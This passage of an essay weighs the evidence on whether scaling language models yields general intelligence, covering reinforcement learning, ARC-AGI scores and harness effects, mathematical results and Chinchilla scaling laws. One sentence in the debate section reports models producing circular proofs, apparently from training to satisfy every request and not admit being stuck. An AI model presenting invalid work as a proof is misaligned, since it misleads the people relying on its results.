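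A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model works through the steps in 1 percent of its attempts and guesses in the rest. Working through the steps always gives the right answer, and guessing does so half the time, so the model is right 50.5 percent of the time. Each round of training keeps the correct attempts and teaches the model to imitate them. This keeps all the worked solutions but only half of the guesses, so the odds of a worked solution double with each round. After ten rounds, the model works through the steps about 91 percent of the time.

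If the model never wrote out the steps to begin with, its guesses would still earn a reward half the time, but training would have no good method to strengthen. Frequent rewards can therefore fail to guide learning.

Pretraining helps by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point. In a comment on Wyeth's essay, p.b. noted that reinforcement learning got its reputation for difficulty from systems that started from scratch. Teaching a model to combine steps it already knows may be much easier than also teaching it the steps. Developers can also begin with easier problems, where success is more common, and raise the difficulty as the model improves.

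### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does occasionally, pretraining might limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by measuring how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and eventually solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions already within their range, and narrowed that range somewhat.

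The measure favours the original models. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The model can also reach some correct answers by luck, though Yue and colleagues checked a sample of the reasoning by hand. A user who can't recognise the correct attempt gets little benefit from it.

Better odds on each step can also amount to a new ability on a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, errors are independent and any error makes the whole task fail. A model with a 50 percent chance of getting each step right would practically never finish, even with billions of attempts. If training raises that chance to 99.9 percent, the model finishes about 90 percent of the time, even though training has only strengthened something it could already do half the time.

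Other studies found gains from reinforcement learning that the original model could not match with more attempts. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports that longer reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks enabled a small model to solve some problems that the original failed to solve however many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation after another. It learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including combinations of more than two. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

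These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because a short round of training on familiar mathematics does little to push a model toward new methods. They suggest that reinforcement learning can build new skills from existing ones. There is less evidence that it can create a skill when the model lacks the component skills, and some reason to doubt it, because such a model would rarely produce a success to reward.

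### How the cost grows with depth

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much reinforcement learning a model needs as the reasoning gets longer. They generated logic puzzles with made-up facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". The model had to decide which of four statements followed from them. The depth *D* of a puzzle is the number of levels in the proof. For each depth, the researchers counted the training steps *T* that Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. The results closely fitted a power law:

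*T* ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ depended on the order of training and the kind of logic. It was 1.05 for puzzles that used only if-then rules and 2.60 for those that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". The table shows how many times as much training deeper proofs would need under each exponent.

| Rules in the puzzles | Depth of the training puzzles | Exponent | Twice the depth | Ten times the depth |
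|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | Mixed | 1.05 | 2.1 | 11 |
| With "and" | Gradually deeper | 1.33 | 2.5 | 21 |
| With "and" | Mixed | 1.70 | 3.2 | 50 |
| With "and" | Greatest depth only | 2.36 | 5.1 | 229 |
| All five kinds | Gradually deeper | 2.30 | 4.9 | 200 |
| All five kinds | Mixed | 2.60 | 6.1 | 398 |

This is encouraging for the scaling argument, because exponential growth fitted the study's data worse. With exponential growth, each extra level would multiply the training needed by the same factor, and deep reasoning would soon become impractical to train. The last column is less certain than the others, since it extends the trend well beyond most of the depths tested. The study also measures training mainly in steps. A step takes more computation when the model writes a longer chain of thought, so total computation may rise faster than the exponents suggest.

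The models didn't learn a method that works at every depth. Those trained on the deepest puzzles with all five kinds of rule did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. Wang and colleagues also found that training on the richest logic raised the average score on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 49.4 to 60.1 percent. They conclude that trouble with long reasoning is not inherent in transformers and that better training could overcome it.

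That conclusion is plausible for problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, that have easier versions to start from and answers that software can check. Running a company has neither, because results take years and depend on much besides the manager's decisions. The premise that training finds the right weights is therefore fairly secure where good written steps or reliable scores exist, and much less secure elsewhere. This holds on both the strict and broad readings, because tools and extra memory don't give training a way to identify good decisions.

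### The claim that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much more general argument. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any machine learning method. The engineer must produce a program of limited size that predicts human behaviour slightly better than chance. They prove that no efficient method can do this in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. They conclude that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning the resources needed grow far too quickly for it to be practical.

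Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples could come from any distribution of situations and behaviours, whereas human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of solution that a given learning system tends to find.

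The parity problem illustrates Guerzhoy's point. It is hard because the hidden set could be any of 155 million. If the designers knew that the set was always the first 15 bits, they could build that into the network and there would be nothing left to learn. A proof that no method works for every possible set is little evidence that a method would fail on one set with a known pattern. Networks also learn to recognise handwriting and predict English text, although no efficient method could learn every conceivable pattern in images or text. Guerzhoy's reply therefore seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it leaves open whether human thinking has the kind of structure that gradient descent can find.

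Sceptics can make a more modest claim about how much computation training needs. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* compares language models to insertion sort, a simple method that orders a list by placing one item at a time. Insertion sort can sort a list of a million items, but its running time grows with the square of the list's length *N*, while better methods take time proportional to *N* log *N*. For a billion items, insertion sort takes roughly 30 million times as long. The essay suggests that language models may likewise be able to learn any given task, yet rely so much on memorisation that learning everything people do would take too much computation.

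## Does learned ability carry over to new kinds of problem?

A language model could master everything in its training data and still fail at a new problem that a person with the same knowledge would solve. Sceptics think language models usually fail in this way, and that enormous training sets hide it. If they are right, developers will have to gather data and find a way to score answers for each new kind of work. This would be hardest for research, because nobody has examples of discoveries that haven't been made yet. If ability does carry over, training only has to cover a representative sample of what people do.

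### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so he thinks a test score means little unless we know how much built-in knowledge and practice produced it. A chess program can beat every human player, but its developers gave it that skill through hand-written rules or millions of practice games, and it can't play draughts.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker came up with it instead of copying it, even if someone else had it first. He argues that children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and attach the word later, while language models take their concepts from people. He also doubts that models can learn from text how to originate ideas, because mathematicians publish their proofs and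 leave out nearly all the false starts.

Demski agreed that the models of the time did poorly on novel problems. He could discuss textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model and find no mistakes, but it made basic errors when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. He suspected that the circular proofs came from training models to satisfy every request, which discourages them from admitting they are stuck.

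He nevertheless thought models could go very far without originating much. They might approach what he calls the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining what people already know. No one person knows all of chemistry and medicine, so people probably haven't drawn many of these conclusions yet. The inductive closure adds the general rules one can infer from known cases. Demski cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the necessary concepts and had only learned to attach a name to them.

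That is a fair reading of the experiment, but a critic could describe almost any success this way, including most human discoveries. Benson-Tilsen's better point is that when a model does something impressive, we should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than we thought, and partly that the task requires less general intelligence than we thought. A test is therefore most informative if sceptics have agreed in advance that it requires the ability they think models lack.

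### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to put his definition into practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, describes how the series developed. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might move objects as if gravity were pulling them, or remove everything except the largest shape. The puzzles use no language and assume only basic ideas about objects and space. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

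*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most AI approaches scored below 20 percent on ARC until 2024. Scores rose when competitors trained their models further during the test, reaching 53.5 percent in 2024, and when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3. Larger pretrained models did not cause the rise, since models that answer without reasoning still did badly in March 2026.

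The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its rules have more steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. eWeek reported early scores of 60 percent for a human panel and 1 percent for OpenAI's o1-pro. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on the second version and 97.5 percent on the first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had called it unlikely that language models alone would reach 85 percent on the first version before hybrid systems did.

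The foundation suspects that the high scores overstate the gain in general ability. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles will then resemble puzzles from the model's training. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, though this doesn't show that anyone included it deliberately.

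Much smaller systems can solve some ARC puzzles when they are built specifically for them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles in the first version and about 17 percent in the second. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13 percent on the second version's public puzzles for a program with no neural network. These systems can't do the other things a language model does, so an ARC score is evidence of general intelligence only if the system wasn't built for ARC.

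### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 135 games, and developers can see only 25 of them. The designers made the hidden games different from the public ones.

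The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a fairly typical successful human finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Later levels count for more, and the total for each game is capped at 100 percent. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 percent. Finishing every level with five times as many actions as the human earns only 4 percent, so you can't tell from a low score how many levels a model finished. The foundation had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two completed it, so the claim that people can solve all the games doesn't mean an average person would finish them all.

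The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at release was 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later revised its scoring, so The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave slightly different figures, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37 percent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists later scores of 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day in a different test setup.

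### One model with two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries the model's written replies from one turn to the next but discards any hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning too and condenses the history when it gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives percentage scores for each amount of reasoning that users can select.

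| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Standard harness therefore largely measures how well a model copes with losing its hidden reasoning. This could also explain why Astra did better in that harness with no reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

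In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol, with two settings enabled, finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3 percent with the two settings, compared with an official score of 7.8 percent. That is almost a fivefold increase, whereas OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures may cover different games. Chollet responded that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the test.

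The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. However, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history both add memory to the network, so the 99.9 percent result supports the broad reading of the scaling claim more clearly than the strict one.

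In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The efficiency gap has closed on Chollet's own criterion, at least as this test measures it. But the test counts only actions in the game, not the computation behind each action or what the model learned in training. The 99.9 percent run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human players were paid about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

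ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format, unlike most situations outside a test. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. An EconoTimes article on the two scores (October 2026) adds that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work, which leaves open whether the model meets OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

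### Training towards the test

Leading developers beat each ARC test within about a year and a half of starting a determined effort. We would expect this if models were becoming more general, but also if developers trained them on whatever skills the latest test required. Keeping the games hidden protects against memorisation, but a company could still build thousands of similar games and train its models to explore them.

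Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and one game is a small sample.

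In an earlier experiment, researchers studied three of the public games and wrote strategies for Opus 4.6, and the foundation then tried these strategies on the other games. The model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another game. The model could evidently read the screen and follow a good strategy, but the strategies people had written for some games didn't help with all the others.

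Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because it did well on nearly all the hidden games, which are meant to differ from one another and from the public ones. Practice on similar games could still have helped it. Researchers could test this by giving Astra an unfamiliar kind of interactive task designed after its release and comparing it with people who are equally new to the task.

### Models of the world

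Some sceptics think language models transfer poorly because they learn surface patterns instead of how the world works. LeCun, who holds a version of this view, favours systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out unimportant detail, and that learn partly by acting. According to Transformer, a robot using one such system, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could move objects it had not seen before.

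Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns from prediction alone. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted further positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains these paths with a force

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*. If the network had learned this law, it should have needed little extra training to predict the forces themselves. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got one that made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

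This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of causes. Astronomers could predict orbits well with Kepler's laws decades before Newton explained them with a force. The network's training didn't reward it for finding the force. But the network trained only on orbits, while a large language model has trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law. It's unclear whether such a model will use the law when a problem doesn't mention physics.

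Board games provide evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. When they changed those vectors to represent a different position, the network predicted legal moves for that position, so it was using something like a board. But when Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged, so it had learned the parts of the game it needed to predict legal moves.

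Astra's play suggests that larger models can also build such a model of an unfamiliar world while they are using it. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate one maze game, then added programs for combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic models of the games. They seem closer to what LeCun says is missing than anything in the orbit experiment, though a game with a few exact rules is much easier to model than a company or a kitchen.

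### New knowledge

In February 2025, Wyeth wrote that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had contributed no new insight to any science. He found this surprising, because a person who knew as much would have made many connections. Commenters objected that most people would also fail this test. Demski passed on a second-hand story of a chemist who fixed a failed synthesis using a language model's suggestion and could not find the idea anywhere online. Wyeth told another commenter that he would completely change his mind if a model were the main contributor to a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics.

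Models have since become much better at mathematics. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. Because the answers were already known, the test measures the ability to solve difficult problems more than the ability to do original mathematics.

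Open problems are a better test of originality, though a problem listed as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described problem 728 on the list as solved more or less autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution that anyone could find. By mid-2026, Alberto was treating the refutation of an Erdős conjecture as almost routine. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about whether loops in a network can cover every link exactly twice.

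In October 2026, OpenAI went further in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, publishing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the rest may contain errors. Even when a proof passes this check, a person must confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the result is interesting. Mathematicians will need a long time to assess the full set, but Wyeth's 2025 claim no longer holds, because he asked for only one good paper.

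This evidence counts less against Benson-Tilsen's position. Every theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down, so proving one stays within the deductive closure of human knowledge. A model might have found its proofs by trying many combinations of known techniques. The results therefore support Demski, who predicted that this ceiling would be very high, more strongly than they support the view that models originate concepts. A proof that introduced a new idea, which mathematicians then used elsewhere, would be much harder for Benson-Tilsen to explain.

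The evidence outside mathematics is weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times). If so, the originality may have been largely the group's. Credit is hard to assign when the model's context includes unpublished work.

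In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by giving agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents, based on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a general limit, authors may judge work on their own subject harshly, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the results fit the rest of the evidence, since the agents handled work that software could check and fell short where success depended on judgement.

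### Uneven ability

GPT-5.6 Sol could apparently settle an open conjecture, yet it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on simple video games. A person who can do such mathematics can usually learn a simple game. The harness explains part of the gap, but even the 38.3 percent the model scored with a different harness is far below what its mathematics would suggest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is uneven in a milder way. It came first in a combined ranking of models in late 2026 but trailed competitors in programming and knowledge work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It also had the best result on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, but scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

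The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's explanation is that reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covered it well and software can tell exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but much of science doesn't meet the second. Human reasoning also depends partly on familiarity with the subject, although the paper says it isn't tied to knowledge of a field. People do much better on a well-known logic puzzle about checking a rule when the rule concerns under-age drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers, though the logic is the same. Human ability is uneven too, but employers and test designers already know where the gaps are.

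If the gaps are many and separate, developers may be able to close them one by one. A participant in the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued that there would always be another gap nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can try again each time they fail, and that they don't need to close every gap themselves if models become good enough at AI research to take over. Benson-Tilsen answered that a system can learn task after task without becoming any more creative, and that the remaining research needs creative ideas.

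Patching could be enough if general intelligence means passing a test based on a list of occupations and the list stays fixed long enough for developers to work through it. Patching can't satisfy Chollet's definition, because each patch adds a skill without improving the system's ability to learn new ones. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this ability has itself improved, at least in small worlds with exact rules and a clear way to win.

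## What more data and compute would buy

Closing a model's gaps one at a time takes data and computing power, and so does training a larger model in the hope that it will have fewer gaps. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's next-token predictions, but it is much harder to say how useful that improvement will be.

### The scaling formula

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the loss, which is the average penalty per token in pretraining:

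*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training data.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters (*N*) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*D*). The size term is then about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, and adding *E* gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would lower the predicted loss to 1.81. Because training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, this would require 100 times the compute.

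*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later disputed the constants. It recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was that β, which should have been 0.2849, had been rounded. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. The table compares the two versions.

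| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

In both versions, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half the loss that training could still remove. The last rows are less certain, because the largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. The constants are also hard to fit reliably. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

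A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 14 to 16 percent. These gains multiply across tokens, so the larger model gives a passage of 1,000 tokens about 10⁵³ times as much probability as the smaller one does.

### From better prediction to general ability

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, set out a simple argument that better prediction leads to general intelligence, to criticise it. Some problems are thought to be AI-complete, meaning that solving one would solve every other problem in AI. Answering questions as well as a person does is a common candidate. A model can answer a question by predicting the words that follow it, so next-word prediction would be AI-complete too. Prediction improves smoothly with more parameters, data and training, and the trend leads to at least human-level prediction. A large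 enough model should therefore be generally intelligent.

Skalse objected that GPT-3 already predicted the next word better than people, yet couldn't answer questions as well as they could. The evidence about prediction comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), in which 60 people guessed the next token in random web passages. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest.

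The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who don't normally divide words into tokens. The gap was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words. But newer models have moved further ahead. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words so much better than readers do that they have become less useful for explaining how people read.

Shlegeris and colleagues argue that a good predictor may still write badly. To predict well, a model has to spread its probability over everything that might come next, including rare names and quirks of style, whereas a writer needs only one sensible continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning.

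Human-level prediction is therefore the wrong target, but the argument might work with a more demanding one. At a low enough loss, a model might answer any question correctly if prompted well. Or its network might contain all the components of intelligence, which developers would then have to extract.

The writer Gwern had already given a reason to expect something like this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, even important improvements hardly change the average. If a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader notices the mistake, but always guessing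 between "he" and "she" would add less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss. Describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later adds even less. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because a model can eliminate them only by reasoning.

He also estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, over 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. The guessing experiments make it doubtful that people were ahead, but his main point doesn't depend on that. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a difficult inference, and a careful reader would give the right token a probability of 0.99 while the model gives it 0.5. This failure adds only 0.0007 to the model's average loss, whereas the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12. A model can therefore beat people on average through its knowledge of names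 and phrases and still do worse where the text requires difficult inference.

This supports Gwern's claim that a small fall in loss can hide a large gain in reasoning. It also means we can't use the loss to determine whether that gain has happened, since a model that memorised more facts might improve by the same amount. Gwern acknowledged this possibility, and wrote that training might need more text than exists before the subtle patterns outweighed the superficial ones. He knew of nobody who could predict which abilities a model would have at a given loss.

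Skalse also objected that a table storing every passage in its training data, along with what came next, would reach the lowest possible loss if it had enough data. Nobody thinks such a table is a practical route to general intelligence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, so almost any new text would be missing from the table. The argument therefore also needs the premise that language models reach the required loss with an amount of data and compute that somebody can supply.

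### The supply of text

The third row of the table calls for 140 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The estimate already allows for poor-quality text and for using good text more than once. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split in the same way, would take 1,400 trillion tokens, more than the top of that range.

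How much more data would help depends on which constants are right. With 300 trillion tokens and unlimited parameters, the loss would be 0.036 above its floor under the published constants, but only 0.011 above it under the refitted ones. If the refitted constants are right, a model trained on all public text would gain little from more text of the same kind. Any remaining weaknesses would have to come from what the text lacks, or from rare inferences that barely affect the average loss.

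Developers can also train on the same text several times. Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit faded. Synthetic data can add more, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can remove the mistakes. Patel's sceptic pointed out in 2023 that most reasoning has no clear winning condition like that of Go, and this is still a problem for much professional work.

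Better training methods could reduce the need for text. BabyLM, an annual competition, limits entrants to at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by early adolescence. In the first round, in 2023, the best entry roughly matched models trained on trillions of words on a test of grammar. The organisers of the second round found that entries that used more compute tended to score higher, so entrants were partly making up for scarce text with more computation. These results suggest that models can learn a language from far less text, but a small model that has mastered grammar still lacks most of the knowledge that an accountant or a chemist needs.

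### Power and money

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could run about 473,000 chips and do the computation in the third row of the table in 144 days. Doing 100 times as much computation in the same time with the same chips would take about 95 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average electricity use in the United States.

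Spending has also grown too large to increase a hundredfold. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. That is around 0.6 percent of the world's annual output, so a hundredfold increase would take it to around 60 percent. Not all of this money goes to AI, and much of the AI hardware serves customers instead of training models.

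In Patel's imagined debate from 2023, the believer argued that developers could scale up GPT-4 10,000-fold before the cost reached 1 percent of world output, and noted that British railway investment peaked at 7 percent of the country's output in 1847. So there may be room for several more doublings, but another hundredfold increase would have to come mostly from cheaper computation.

Developers also have reasons not to aim for the lowest loss their compute could reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for much longer because it costs less to run afterwards.

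### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formula for pretraining doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which has a different measure of success, such as the share of problems a model solves. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that an S-shaped curve fitted this share better than a power law:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*_max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*s*)

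Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the starting score and *R*_max is the ceiling. The model has made half of its possible gain at *C*_mid, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. Some changes to training raise the ceiling, while others only help the model approach it faster. A developer who compares two methods in short runs may therefore choose the one with the lower ceiling.

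For example, suppose a model starts at 40 percent, has a ceiling of 80 percent and gets halfway between the two after 10,000 hours of chip time, with *s* = 1. It scores 60 percent at that point, 76 percent after 100,000 hours and just under 80 percent after a million. The first tenfold increase in chip time adds 16 points and the next adds about 3.

The ceiling varies by model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the study matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pretraining can therefore reduce the compute needed for later training. But the tests used new problems of the same type as the training problems, so the curves don't predict performance on other kinds of work.

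*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only beyond the reach of most training runs. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, both gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute used to fit them, while results in coding and planning varied more. A test at twice the compute can't show whether there is a plateau at ten times.

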